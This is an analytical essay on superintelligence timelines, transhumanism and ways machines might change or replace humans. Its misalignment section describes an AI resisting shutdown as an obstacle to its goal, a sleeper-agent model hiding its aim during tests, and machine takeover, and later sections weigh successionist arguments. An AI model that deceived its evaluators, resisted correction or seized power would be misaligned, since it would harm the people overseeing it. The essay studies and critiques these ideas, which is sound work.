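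Other models extrapolate compute. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra estimated how much computing it would take to match the human brain and when a developer could afford it. Her median date was about 2050. Updated versions give dates around 2030, mainly because compute and algorithms improved faster than she had assumed. Estimates of the brain's computing power differ by orders of magnitude. If the true requirement is a thousand times larger than expected, the date arrives only about four years later if training compute keeps growing fivefold a year, but seventeen years later if it grows 50 percent a year.

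Growth in AI computing power may well slow. Wiblin expects the AI industry to be using a huge share of the world's new chips by 2030, after which it can no longer expand by taking them from phones and games. Forecasts based on computing power also depend on the unproven assumption that enough of it produces AGI.

### *AI 2027* and its revisions

*AI 2027*, which Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025, describes one possible future in detail. AI takes over programming at a leading company, then speeds up AI research, and superintelligence follows within about a year. A story like this makes the assumptions easy to see and lets readers check each step against events. It can also seem more probable than it is, since each added detail makes the whole story less likely.

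The year in *AI 2027*'s title was the authors' single most likely year for the milestone, but not their median. Someone can give 2027 a 20 percent chance, more than any other year, and still think the milestone will probably come after 2030. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) gives the authors' medians for AGI, defined as AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Kokotajlo's median was 2028 when *AI 2027* was published and December 2030 by January 2026, while his co-author Eli Lifland's went from 2031 to 2035.

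Newspapers treated this as a retreat. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* reported that the authors had moved autonomous coding from 2027 to the early 2030s and superintelligence to 2034. The authors objected that several such articles had compared the most likely year in the old forecast with the median in the new one. But the medians had also shifted later by two to four years, so the newspapers were right that the forecast had been delayed.

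The forecasts then shifted earlier. In April 2026 Kokotajlo moved his median for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. An automated coder is an AI so useful that the leading company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Both men also moved their AGI medians about a year and a half earlier.

In August the AI Futures Project began extrapolating company revenue and how much AI speeds up programmers, in addition to task length. For the programmer speed-up, Kokotajlo's median guesses were that programmers now work twice as fast, that the gain (the speed-up minus 1) doubles every five months, and that an automated coder corresponds to a twentyfold speed-up. The gain would then grow from 1 to 19 in a little over four doublings, or 21 months, which gives a date of May 2028. Starting from a speed-up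 of 1.04, which he considers roughly a lower bound, the same calculation gives 2030.

All three methods gave similar dates, so Kokotajlo became somewhat more confident. But the same few people chose the inputs for all three, and they acknowledged that they might have been unconsciously biased towards their existing views. They also estimated that events were moving at 70 to 90 percent of the speed in *AI 2027*. Their next update, on 10 November 2026, was titled "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All".

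AI companies have also given dates. Sam Altman said in October 2025 that OpenAI had an internal goal of building an automated AI researcher by March 2028, and the company repeated this goal in September 2026. Anthropic predicted in March 2025 that AI as capable as Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines would emerge in late 2026 or early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* was sceptical of that forecast. A goal is weaker evidence than a forecast, and both can help a company attract money. But these companies also see unreleased models, so it would be a mistake to ignore their dates.

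### How earlier forecasts turned out

Forecasters have long predicted human-level machines too early. In 1965, Good thought an ultraintelligent machine would probably appear in the twentieth century, and the earlier of Vinge's two limits passed in 2023. RAND cites an analysis of a small set of past predictions, which found that forecasters tend to put AGI 15 to 25 years ahead no matter when they are asked.

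Recent forecasts of when AI would gain particular skills have more often been too late than too early. Experts and superforecasters both underestimated progress on three well-known tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. In the spring 2026 survey, the median expert predicted that the length of tasks AI can complete with 80 percent reliability would reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. Mythos Preview had almost reached that length before the survey closed.

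Some forecasters have done well over short periods. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that the median forecast was mostly accurate on benchmarks related to AI research. Half of those forecasters also expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030. *AI 2027* correctly predicted the rise of automated coding in early 2026, but incorrectly predicted that China would have merged its AI projects by mid-2026.

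These records are compatible, because AI can pass one test after another ahead of schedule and still be far from AGI if many more tests remain. Correctly predicting next year's benchmark scores is therefore only modest evidence that a forecaster's date for AGI is right. Nobody has a record of correct AGI forecasts, since none has come true yet. The Metaculus forecast moved forty years earlier in about six years, so its earlier forecasters were either badly wrong or far too confident. The next revision could be towards an earlier or a later date, as Kokotajlo's changes in both directions show.

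The old failures are still a poor reason to assume that AGI is distant. AI safety researcher Paul Christiano wrote in March 2026 that "we no longer have strong quantitative indicators that transformative AI isn't coming soon". Someone could have pointed to such indicators in 1965 or 1993, when computers were far weaker.

### Ord's case for wide margins

The philosopher Toby Ord thinks most people who discuss these dates are too sure of them. In a July interview, 80,000 Hours' *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), he lists fourteen common mistakes. Several apply to the methods above, such as extending a trend without knowing what level it has to reach, assuming that compute will keep growing at the same rate, and quoting a forecaster's median without the error bars. Another is confusing what could happen with what will. The AI Futures Project encountered this confusion with its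 own dates, and clarified in August that they assume work proceeds as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowing it down.

Ord's median forecast is 2038 for AI that is capable of taking over the world and that at least doubles the speed of scientific progress. His 80 percent range runs from about three years away to more than a hundred. He suspects that recent gains depend on tasks whose answers a computer can check, such as proofs. The same trial and error would be harder to use for learning to run a café, because an AI might have to bankrupt 100,000 cafés before it learned how.

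He also argued that AI had not shown the judgement to decide which experiments to run. That point has weakened since July, because by October the best model was choosing small experiments more efficiently than human experts. The café problem remains, however. Wiblin, who thinks fully automated AI research is plausible by 2028, also found that AI was still poor at messy practical work and that nobody outside the companies knows how much training on checkable tasks helps with that.

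Even a superintelligence might need time to become useful. Ord compares it to a brilliant graduate who has never held a job and would lack the experience to run Apple. He guesses the delay could last from six months to twenty years, depending on the work. This is a reason to expect slower economic change, but it is less reassuring about a system whose dangerous skills, such as hacking, require little workplace experience.

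### Why the date matters for restraint

Suppose governments need five years to negotiate and enforce a pause. If superintelligence would otherwise arrive in 2030, the pause would come too late, and only a quick and probably crude measure could help. If it would arrive in 2060, a three-year pause starting now would end decades before the danger. During that pause, people would go without useful technology, and safety researchers would be studying systems that may have little in common with the dangerous ones.

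If superintelligence is near, a pause is urgent but hard to arrange. If it is far off, there is time to arrange one, but starting early looks wasteful. In 2023, Wiblin decided against signing a well-known call for a pause. By July 2026, with his timelines about a year shorter, he thought the benefits of slowing down would soon outweigh the downsides.

Uncertainty about when superintelligence will arrive doesn't justify assuming the most convenient date. Ord told Wiblin to imagine a town near a volcano, where some experts expect an eruption within a year and others in ten years or more. The town needs an evacuation plan now and should also start on earthworks that take years to finish. The equivalent for AI is to prepare emergency measures in case superintelligence arrives early, while starting on treaties and institutions that would be ready only if it arrives later.

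Governments could also agree in advance on which signs would make them act. RAND suggests reconsidering long timelines if AI can complete software projects lasting several weeks by itself, or if it automates more than half of AI research. Waiting for such a sign avoids pausing decades too soon, but it works only if governments then have enough time to act before superintelligence arrives. In an intelligence explosion they might have only a few months, and AI companies would probably see the sign before any government did.

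## How could superintelligence change or replace human beings?

A superintelligence that only answered questions would leave people as they are. A trans-human future would follow only if people turned its answers into treatments or implants, if they let it make their decisions, or if it acted against their wishes. Each route has several steps, some much less certain than others.

### Biology: rejuvenation and enhancement

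In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei imagines millions of copies of an AI model that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, working at 10 to 100 times human speed. They would do a biologist's whole job, including designing experiments and telling people or laboratory robots how to run them. He predicts they could make 50 to 100 years of biological progress in 5 to 10 years.

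Amodei estimates that more than half of all progress in biology comes from about one major discovery a year, usually a new way to measure or alter living things. He thinks better researchers could make such discoveries ten times as often. Biologists have known about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, since the 1980s, but they took another 25 years to realise that it could edit genes. They were missing an idea that more intelligent researchers might have had sooner.

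He expects the results to include the end of most cancer, a human lifespan of about 150 years, and control over weight, appearance and reproduction. He also thinks we can probably improve people's cognitive abilities across the board, which would do the most to make enhanced people more capable than unmodified ones.

Some of these predictions extend past trends further than the trends can support. Amodei notes that cancer death rates have been falling by about 2 percent a year, and concludes that most cancer would disappear this century anyway. A hundred years at that pace would remove 87 percent of cancer deaths. The 95 percent reduction he considers possible would take almost 150 years, so AI would have to improve on the trend as well as speed it up. He also points out that life expectancy almost doubled in the twentieth century, but that happened mostly because fewer children died. Doubling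 it again would mean slowing ageing. Amodei acknowledges this difference, and his evidence that it can be done is that some drugs extend the maximum lifespan of rats by 25 to 50 percent and that some turtles live for 200 years.

The weakest step is testing treatments on people. Amodei argues that trials are slow largely because most drugs barely work, so detecting their benefit takes a huge study. The COVID vaccines worked very well, and regulators approved them in nine months. In a later interview he speculated that trials might eventually take one year. Ruxandra Teslo, who writes about biology, objects in *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* that a lack of intelligence is rarely the main barrier to progress.

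Ageing is the hardest case, because even with an excellent drug, researchers would need decades to show that it lets fifty-year-olds reach 150. Amodei hopes for biomarkers, measurements that would quickly reveal whether a drug slows ageing. Researchers would first have to learn which measurements predict a longer life, and a drug that works in a new way might improve the measurement without helping people live longer.

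Enhanced people might also fall behind AI. Growiec and Prettner expect AI's abilities to grow much faster than human ones, even with technological assistance. People could therefore live to 150 with excellent memories and still be less capable than the machines that made these improvements possible.

### Merger: implants and brain emulation

Some people hope to keep up with machines by connecting their brains to them. A brain–computer interface uses electrodes to record or stimulate neurons. The first person to receive an implant from the company Neuralink, in January 2024, could move a computer cursor by thinking. The device had 1,024 electrodes, about one for every 84 million of the brain's roughly 86 billion neurons.

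Better implants could carry far more information, but the human brain would still think at its old speed. If the machine did nearly all the thinking, the person might add little and slow it down. The main weakness of this kind of merger is that there may be no reason to keep the human part involved.

Brain emulation avoids that problem by moving the whole mind into software. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, describe how to scan a particular brain and build a model faithful enough to behave in essentially the same way. They distinguish this from simulation, which copies only the outward results. A chatbot trained on someone's letters might imitate her replies, but an emulation would produce them through the same internal processes as her brain.

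The work has three stages:

- **Scanning.** Technicians preserve the brain, cut it into pieces and image every piece. Experts at a 2007 workshop in Oxford mostly agreed on a resolution of 5 × 5 × 50 nanometres, because the thinnest nerve fibres are about 50 nanometres wide or less. At one byte per point, a cubic millimetre would take up 800 terabytes and a whole brain about a billion terabytes.
- **Interpretation.** Software traces the cells through the images, finds the synapses (the connections between neurons), and estimates how each part behaves.
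- **Simulation.** A computer runs the resulting model together with a simulated body and surroundings, so that the emulated brain has something to sense and control.

Researchers have mapped small brains and small pieces of larger ones. In 2024 the FlyWire project published a wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. In 2025 the MICrONS project published a map of a cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex, with about 200,000 cells and 500 million synapses. A human brain has more than a million times that volume.

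Emulating a brain would require only a list of its parts and the rules by which they affect one another, not an understanding of how it produces intelligence. It also depends on what Sandberg and Bostrom call scale separation, meaning that below some level of detail, the particulars stop mattering. For example, a program that imitates an old games console can follow the ones and zeros and ignore the individual electrons. Turbulent water lacks scale separation because tiny eddies can change the whole flow.

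Most of the workshop's experts thought the right level of detail for emulating a brain was somewhere between the firing of individual neurons and the concentrations of chemicals inside them. Two suspected that the first emulations might need the states and positions of protein complexes, which would require far more data. Sandberg and Bostrom accept that emulation is infeasible if no level is sufficient. The assumption that a sufficient level exists is the weakest part of the case for emulation, because building a bigger scanner can't settle whether it is true.

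Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, found a significant chance that brain emulation would succeed before 2064 if it is feasible at all. Amodei thinks emulation is almost certainly possible in principle, but expects it to take longer than the five to ten years he allows for his medical predictions. Cutting up the brain would destroy the original, so the value of emulation depends on whether the copy would be the same person.

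### Gradual loss of control

People might also stay alive and unmodified while machines take over their decisions. Growiec and Prettner explain how this could happen without anyone planning it. A firm saves time and money by letting AI decide, and firms that would rather keep people in charge may have to follow or lose their customers. If two firms start out the same size, and the one run by people grows 10 percent a year while the one run by AI grows 20 percent, then after twenty years the firm run by people has about 15 percent of their combined business. Armies face similar pressure if an enemy's AI can choose a target before a human officer has read the report.

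Kulveit and colleagues named this process "gradual disempowerment" in 2025. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) summarises their argument that people would lose influence over the economy as machines replaced their labour, over culture as AI produced more of what they read and watch, and over politics as AI ran more of the state. Each loss could make the others worse. A government that no longer needs its citizens' work or taxes has less reason to listen to them, so it may do less to protect their incomes.

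This process doesn't require any AI to seek power, and every step may look sensible to the people who take it. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), it becomes permanent disempowerment only if people lose both their influence and every realistic means of regaining it. For example, a parliament might keep the legal right to switch off the AI that runs the hospitals but be unable to do so without killing patients.

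There is a little evidence of something similar in individuals. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) searched 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for ones that could distort a user's beliefs or values or lead the user to act against them. Some users asked Claude to write every message in a romance and apparently sent the messages unchanged. The most common severe problem, the potential to distort a user's beliefs about reality, occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. Moderate and severe cases seemed to become more common in feedback that users submitted between late 2024 and late 2025, though this may be because different users were sending feedback.

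Users also rated these conversations higher than average, which gives companies that compete for users some incentive to offer more of them. But following an AI's romantic advice is very different from losing control of a government, and the study provides little evidence on whether one leads to the other.

Tom Davidson raises the main objections in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*. People would stop earning wages, but some would still own the companies, machines and land, and their AI systems could invest for them. Governments could tax any income that went to AIs. If AI is aligned, he finds it hard to see how the few dozen people who run the leading states and AI companies could lose power, since truthful AI advisers would warn them and help them cooperate. He expects most people to lose power to a small elite, and thinks it is about ten times less likely that everyone would lose it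 to well-aligned machines.

Defenders of the argument reply that people can keep formal control after losing real control. British tax officials still work in the king's name, although he has no real say over what they collect. An AI might similarly serve a ministry's institutional interests while the minister signs whatever the AI produces. The comparison is imperfect, because English kings lost much of their power through civil war and revolution rather than gradually.

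Jedlička objects that these scenarios include feedback that makes the problem worse but leave out feedback that would slow it, such as strikes, protests and new laws. People also respond to what they expect to happen. A rumour that a bank will fail can start a run that makes it fail, and the belief that superintelligence is near could likewise cause political upheaval before it arrives. These reactions make a smooth decline less likely, but they don't guarantee that the people who resist will win.

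The weakest part of the argument is the claim that people would fail to correct the problem while they still could. Davidson thinks a slow process would give them time to understand it and respond, with AI's help. That reply is more convincing if the harm appears early. If the first twenty years bring cheap goods and good medicine, most people may see nothing to correct until they can no longer correct it.

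Some people would deliberately give up control to AI. In *Handing over humanity* (2026), Teslo reports that many people in San Francisco regard rule by a benevolent AI as one of the better outcomes, and that an employee of a large AI company told her he could see no other option. She asks how anyone could verify that the AI was benevolent, and when most of humanity would have agreed to be ruled by it.

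Davidson, however, thinks that not handing decisions to a truly aligned AI could be a grave mistake. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) also argues that people might keep control of the things they care about without directly controlling AI systems. An airline passenger, for instance, chooses the destination without flying the plane. But humanity might not be able to switch to another AI the way a passenger can choose another airline next time.

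### Replacement by a misaligned system

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares lead the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in California. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that a superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill every human, and they propose a treaty to prevent it. *The Problem*, a separate, shorter introduction from MIRI, sets out similar reasoning.

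The argument starts from the fact that developers do not write an AI model's goals into it. They train the model by adjusting a huge set of numbers until its behaviour scores well, and several different goals could produce the same behaviour. An assistant that pleases its testers might have acquired the goal of helping people, getting approval, or producing some feature of its answers that happened to coincide with approval. These goals lead to different behaviour only when the assistant can achieve one without the others.

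A superintelligence might have a goal that only roughly matches what its makers wanted. MIRI compares this with evolution, which selected people for having descendants but gave them a taste for sweet and fatty food. That taste led to good nutrition until people invented junk food. A superintelligence would have far more ways than a person to satisfy such a goal.

An AI that can finish a long and difficult project must be good at getting around obstacles, just as the chess program Stockfish finds a new plan whenever its opponent blocks the old one. MIRI argues that a human who tries to switch the AI off or change its goals is also an obstacle.

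Power also helps an AI achieve almost any goal, because it can do more with more money, energy and computers. It could harm people without hating them, because they would be using resources it could use and they might try to stop it.

Finally, MIRI argues that developers would have to succeed the first time they build an AI able to overpower humanity. They can test and correct weaker AIs, but this would be a new kind of system, and a failure could leave nobody to correct it. MIRI's research leaders put the chance of extinction above 90 percent unless governments intervene aggressively.

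Others accept much of this reasoning but give a far lower number. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) split a similar argument into six premises, including that aligned systems will be much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to use. He estimated the probability of each premise assuming the earlier ones were true, then multiplied the estimates to get about 5 percent by 2070, which he later raised to more than 10 percent. To get 90 percent from six such premises, their probabilities would need to average about 98 percent, so MIRI's number is reasonable only for someone who finds nearly every step close to certain.

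One objection is that an AI's goals may not have to be exactly right. *MIRI's "The Problem" hinges on diagnostic dilution* gives the example of an AI that builds stadiums. It would have to plan and overcome obstacles, but that doesn't mean any flaw in its goal would lead to disaster. It might keep solving engineering problems and still stop when its employer cancelled the contract.

Whether a superintelligence would seek power just because power is useful is also open to dispute. Thorstad, in *What power seeking theorems do not show*, challenges mathematical results that supporters use to defend this inference. More money would help most people with most of their goals, but few of them rob banks, because they have other values and might get caught. A superintelligence would have less reason to fear getting caught, so much depends on whether training gives it other values that it would still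 act on when nobody can punish it.

A review in Transformer argues that Yudkowsky and Soares have no compelling explanation for why humans keep monkeys around. If a more intelligent species always removed the others in its way, no monkeys would be left. But people have driven many other species to extinction without wishing them harm, and monkeys survive partly because some people value them and nobody has needed all of their forests. The comparison gives humans some hope of surviving superintelligence, but not of staying in charge.

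Whether there is only one chance depends on how suddenly AI improves. If it improves in small steps, developers can learn from the failures of systems too weak to do lasting damage. MIRI replies that many of the important problems don't appear in weak systems, and that a weak AI may, for example, behave well only because it can't yet win.

Evidence about how well alignment training generalises is mixed. MIRI cites Anthropic's 2024 "Sleeper Agents" experiments, in which a model with secret instructions kept them hidden during evaluations. The experiments show that a model can behave well in a test while having a hidden aim. But researchers gave the model that aim on purpose, so the experiments don't show how often training would create one by accident.

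In a more ordinary example, Sharma and colleagues examined a preference model, a program that scores an AI's answers during training. Developers had explicitly trained it to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, but it still sometimes preferred ones more likely to distort a user's beliefs or take over the user's decisions. Users often rated such answers highly, and the training had not fully carried over to this kind of harm. This supports MIRI's claim that training can fail to produce what developers intended, but sometimes preferring flattering advice is very different from being willing to kill for resources.

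The weakest step in the argument is the one from slightly wrong goals to a determined attempt to take control from everyone. If this step fails, misaligned AI could still cause accidents and serve people badly without replacing them. The argument can still justify caution without being close to certain. In *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a defender of the book says it is hard to be more than 90 percent sure everything will go well, which leaves at least a 10 percent chance of ruin. A critic replies that the book makes a much stronger claim.

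### Superintelligence, consent and reversal

The routes differ in what they require and in whether people could change their minds afterward.

| Route | Does it need superintelligence? | Whose consent does it need? | Could people reverse it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejuvenation and enhancement | No, but AI could speed it up | The patient's, or the parents' for an embryo | They could stop a drug, but not undo a change made before birth |
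| Brain implants | No | The user's | Usually, by switching off or removing the device |
| Brain emulation | Probably not | That of the person scanned | Not if scanning destroys the brain |
| Gradual loss of control | No, only AI that does most work better than people | That of the people who delegate | Early on, but perhaps not later |
| Replacement | Yes, or something close to it | Nobody's | No |

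Consent to enhancement may not be entirely free. If most lawyors had implants that let them read a contract in seconds, a lawyer who refused one might have to find other work. Even if every patient chose enhancement freely, their choices together could leave unenhanced people with less influence than before, just as humans could lose influence if each firm freely chose an AI manager.

The routes can also combine. Gradual delegation could make replacement easier, because an AI that already runs factories, power stations and armies would not have to seize them. Growiec and Prettner expect any AI takeover to be irreversible, whether people hand over power or lose it in a conflict, because the gap between machine and human abilities would keep growing.

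A rule against superintelligence would therefore affect the routes differently. It would work best against replacement by a misaligned system, but it might delay medical treatments that patients want. It might do almost nothing to prevent a gradual loss of control, because firms and governments can hand over their decisions to much less capable machines.

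## Would a trans-human future be a loss?

Almost everyone would agree that it would be a loss if a misaligned machine killed all humans. Other trans-human futures are harder to judge, because people who agree on every fact about them can still disagree about what makes a life or a society good.

Two imaginary cases show where the views differ. In one, Ana starts taking a drug that slows her ageing when she is fifty. She gets a memory implant at eighty and a gene therapy at a hundred, and by three hundred she can learn a language in an afternoon. She chose each step and could have stopped at any of them. In the other, machines govern a country well. Its people are healthy, rich and safe, and the machines listen to complaints, but no election, court or strike can overrule them.

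### The transhumanist argument

In a letter published in *Hughes, Bostrom Respond to Agar in Hastings Center Report* (2007), Nick Bostrom argued from values that people already hold. His reasoning runs roughly as follows:

1. Most people value health, long life and the use of their minds.
2. These things don't stop being valuable at the limits of the present human body.
3. Having them in full would take abilities that no human has now.
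4. So becoming posthuman can be good for a human being, by that person's own standards.

Bostrom supports the second step by arguing that avoiding cancer is still desirable at age seventy. He wrote that if medicine eliminated lethal diseases and other causes of death stayed constant, life expectancy would rise to about a thousand years.

The philosopher Nicholas Agar objected that people have no more reason to adopt the values of posthumans for being cleverer than to adopt the values of dogs for having a better sense of smell. Bostrom replied that people don't need to adopt posthuman values. If they look closely at what they already want, they will find that some of it is beyond the reach of a human body.

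He also compared becoming posthuman to an infant growing up. But nobody has yet been posthuman, so nobody can vouch for that change the way adults can vouch for growing up.

Ana fares well under this argument. People in the machine-run country are healthy and live long, but if they also value deciding how to live together, the country falls short of one of their own standards.

### The reversal test

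Critics reply that longer lives or sharper minds would bring boredom, fiercer competition or worse weapons, and that the losses would outweigh the gains. In *The Reversal Test*, Bostrom and Ord (2006) suspect that many such judgments come from status quo bias, an irrational preference for an option because it keeps things as they are. They cite a survey of California electricity customers, some with a reliable supply and others with a cheaper, unreliable one. About 60 percent of the first group and 58 percent of the second chose to keep the supply they had, and fewer than 6 percent of each group preferred the other group's supply.

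The reversal test is a way to check an objection to a proposed change by considering the opposite change. Suppose people stay healthy until 80 and a treatment would raise this to 90. A critic who thinks the rise would make the world worse has to say whether a cut to 70 would make it better. If she thinks it wouldn't, she is claiming that 80 is a local optimum, a value from which a small move in either direction makes things worse. Few values of any quantity are local optima, so it would be a coincidence if the present one were. She needs a reason to think it is, and if she has none, status quo bias is a likely explanation for her view.

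Someone might have a good reason to keep a human trait as it is. Making everyone four inches taller would bring no obvious benefit and would mean replacing clothes, vehicles and buildings, so Bostrom and Ord accept that height could reasonably stay the same. Evolution may also have optimised some traits, such as heart size relative to body size. But evolution favours people who leave descendants, whether or not they enjoy their old age. Longer lives would also disrupt pensions and careers, though only during the transition, while the gain in lifespan would be permanent.

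Bostrom and Ord's second version of the test also addresses the burdens and risks of making a change. Suppose pollution is about to shorten healthy lives from 80 years to 70, and a permanent treatment would exactly offset the loss. Most people would want the treatment. Many years later the pollution clears, and everyone will now stay healthy until 90 unless they do something harmful, such as taking up heavy smoking. Hardly anyone would recommend smoking to get back to 80. Yet leaving things alone has much the same result as if people had taken the treatment without any pollution.

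The test is convincing for ten extra years of life but much less so for nine hundred. Bostrom and Ord acknowledge in a footnote that it is less conclusive for very large changes, because a wide range of values is more likely to contain an optimum. The best lifespan might be 150, for example. A supporter could apply the test again at 90 and at 100, but the people judging each new step would themselves have changed a little. Bostrom and Ord also accept that a sufficiently radical enhancement might turn someone into a different person, which could be bad for the original person.

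### Agar's species-relativism

Agar makes that kind of change the centre of his case in *Humanity's End* (2010). He does not object to enhancing people to levels within or close to what humans can now reach. He rejects radical enhancement, which would take them far beyond Einstein's intellect or the 122 years that Jeanne Calment lived. He bases this on species-relativism, the view that experiences and ways of living properly valued by members of one species may lack value for members of another.

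The legal philosopher John Danaher reconstructed the argument in *The Species-Relativist Argument* (2011), on his blog Philosophical Disquisitions. In slightly simpler form, it is:

1. What one species properly values may have no value for another.
2. Radical enhancement may create beings who are no longer human.
3. So it may create lives that lack value by human standards.
4. People should not pursue policies that may sacrifice what they value.
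5. So they should not pursue radical enhancement.

Jamie Bronstein of New Mexico State University illustrates the first point in her 2010 review of the book. Chimpanzees are close relatives of humans, but few humans take great joy in picking lice out of each other's hair. Posthumans might be just as indifferent to chess, novels or lifelong marriage.

Almost any policy may sacrifice something people value, so the fourth step would rule out far too much without a threshold for how likely or serious the loss must be. Danaher notes that Agar relies here on the precautionary principle and has not yet filled in those details.

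Blackford (2021), in *Destiny and Desire*, questions the role of species. Agar counts two groups as separate species if their members can't or won't have children together. Blackford points out that radically enhanced people might still marry and have children with everyone else, which would make them human by Agar's definition however long they lived. Human values also vary a great deal and may include a wish to escape human limits, in which case staying as we are could frustrate human values too.

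Agar's more persuasive worries don't depend on species. He thinks people with very long lives might become more afraid of death, since an accident would take centuries from them, and might lose their attachment to the people and causes they love now. According to Danaher in Philosophical Disquisitions (2014), Agar argues in a later book that radical enhancement risks destroying the framework people use to tell what is good or bad for them. Ana at three hundred may be delighted with her life, but her delight comes partly from the implants, and at fifty she had no way to know whether she would have approved of that life.

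Parents and emigrants make choices like this too, and Blackford thinks people's present values already include some openness to change. He recommends going slowly. Ana can compare each stage with the one before while she still remembers it, and can stop if she dislikes what she is becoming. But small changes can add up to a large one. An ability that improves by 2 percent a year, too little to notice, becomes more than seven times as great in a century. If there is a point beyond which Ana has lost something important, she might pass it without facing any choice that seemed major.

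### Hughes turns the argument on machines

Agar's book criticised four transhumanists, including the sociologist James Hughes. Agar feared beings whose abilities people could not understand and who would threaten human autonomy even if they meant well. In *Agar Was Right, Just Not About Posthumans*, Hughes (2026) still rejects Agar's conclusion about enhanced people, but thinks the same reasoning is a strong argument against superintelligent machines. He thinks AI companies are trying to build the kind of beings Agar feared.

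He argues that enhancement has no sharp boundary. Spectacles, vaccines and cochlear implants all changed what the body can do, and none created a species with separate interests. A woman who gets a neural prosthesis for dementia and then a treatment that slows her ageing still votes, pays taxes, grieves and is someone's daughter. People would also become enhanced one at a time, through medical systems that democracies can regulate.

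Most of these examples are too easy, since Agar accepts moderate enhancement and would not object to a prosthesis that restores a failing memory. Ana at three hundred, who may have outlived everyone who knew her as a daughter, is the harder case. Hughes's contrast also depends on how each technology is introduced. An army could enhance a hundred thousand soldiers at once, while a company could release AI slowly and under supervision. His better reasons concern whether we can understand a newcomer's aims and whether a democracy can control the process, and they apply to enhanced humans as well as to AI.

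Hughes proposes what he calls a conservative immigration policy for machines with interests of their own, rather than permanent exclusion. A democratic state would examine their values and behaviour and give them more legal rights as they earned trust. The machine-run country fails this standard because its people can no longer refuse anyone entry.

### Kass, Fukuyama and the Pope on dignity

The bioethicist Leon Kass and the political scientist Francis Fukuyama object to enhancement itself. Kass thinks that mortality makes people take life seriously, and that someone with endless time might never commit to anything. *Beyond Therapy*, a report by a US presidential bioethics council that he chaired, expressed similar doubts about much longer lives. Bostrom and Ord point out that the council came close to applying the reversal test to its own position. It wondered whether the last century's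 gains in lifespan had already gone too far, said it did not want to reverse them, and dropped the subject without explaining why both shorter and longer lives would be worse.

In *Our Posthuman Future* (2002), Francis Fukuyama worried about equality. People differ in strength, talent and wealth, but liberal democracies give them equal rights in the belief that they share an essential human quality, which he called Factor X. If biotechnology gave some people a different nature, the reason for treating everyone as equals might disappear.

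Hughes answered the practical part of this worry in his 2007 letter. Rich families got books and laptops first, he argued, and the remedy was to give them to everyone else too. Bostrom and Ord likewise ask whether it would have been better for nobody to learn to read when only elites had access to education. These replies work if Ana's treatments become cheap, but they are weaker if the first people to get them can use their advantage to keep others out.

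They also do not address Factor X. One answer is that equal rights never depended on a shared nature, since the law already protects a genius and a person with a severe learning disability equally. But there the more capable people agreed to equal protection. Bronstein, following Agar, notes that humans don't let chimpanzees vote, and enhanced people might see unenhanced people the same way.

Pope Leo XIV gives dignity a religious basis. One of the five chapters in his first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas* (Leo XIV, 2026), discusses transhumanism and posthumanism under the heading "What must not be lost". He writes of a humanity "which no machine will ever be able to replace in its splendour" (LaPresse, 2026). He too believes that people can become more than they are, but through divine grace. According to The Pillar's *‘Magnifica humanitas’*, he holds that human potential is fulfilled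 in Christ and the Church.

Someone who doesn't share Leo's faith has little reason to accept that part of the argument, and it gives Ana no medical reason to refuse a treatment. His political demand depends less on theology. The National Catholic Bioethics Center's *Bioethical Insights in Magnifica Humanitas* quotes his call to "disarm" AI, which he explains as "preventing it from dominating humanity" without rejecting technology. A secular democrat could use the same words to object to the machine-run country.

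### Machines as heirs

Successionists welcome what all these writers want to prevent. In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec described intelligent robots as descendants that would inherit human culture instead of human genes. Richard Sutton, who shared the Turing Award for his work on how machines learn by trial and error, argued in a 2023 talk that AI will inevitably succeed humanity and that people should prepare for this and not resist it. Put as an argument, the view needs at least these steps:

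1. The worth of a mind depends on what it can experience, understand and do, whatever its species or material.
2. AI systems can have such minds, perhaps far richer ones than ours.
3. A future full of them could be worth more than human survival.
4. Humanity cannot survive alongside them, or not without spoiling that future.
5. So humanity should make way.

Hughes accepts something close to the claim about species, since he would base moral standing on sentience and consciousness. It is much less certain that AI can have experiences. Scientists have no agreed test for whether it does, and a model trained on human writing can describe feelings whether or not it has any. If our AI heirs felt nothing, they might fill the galaxy with telescopes and music that nobody would enjoy.

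Suppose someone gives our machine successors a one-in-ten chance of having experiences that matter, and thinks a civilisation of beings with such experiences would be worth five times as much as ours. The expected value of replacing humanity is then half that of keeping it. If that civilisation would be worth a thousand times as much as ours, the expected value of replacement is a hundred times that of keeping humanity. The answer depends almost entirely on how much the machine civilisation would be worth, which nobody can measure.

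Some successionists might say that intelligence matters even without experience. Blackford discusses the writer Ted Chu, who thinks humanity should serve cosmic evolution by creating "cosmic beings" that would eventually surpass humans. Blackford asks why anyone is obliged to adopt that goal if it serves nothing people already care about, and finds no convincing answer in Chu's book. Sutton's claim that succession is inevitable isn't a convincing answer either, since few people think they should welcome an early death because death is inevitable.

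Someone who accepts that the machines would have rich experiences still has to explain why humans must disappear. The Earth receives less than a billionth of the sun's light, so machines able to spread through the solar system could leave the planet to humans and give up almost none of that light. If they refused, that would be a reason to think them poor successors to humanity.

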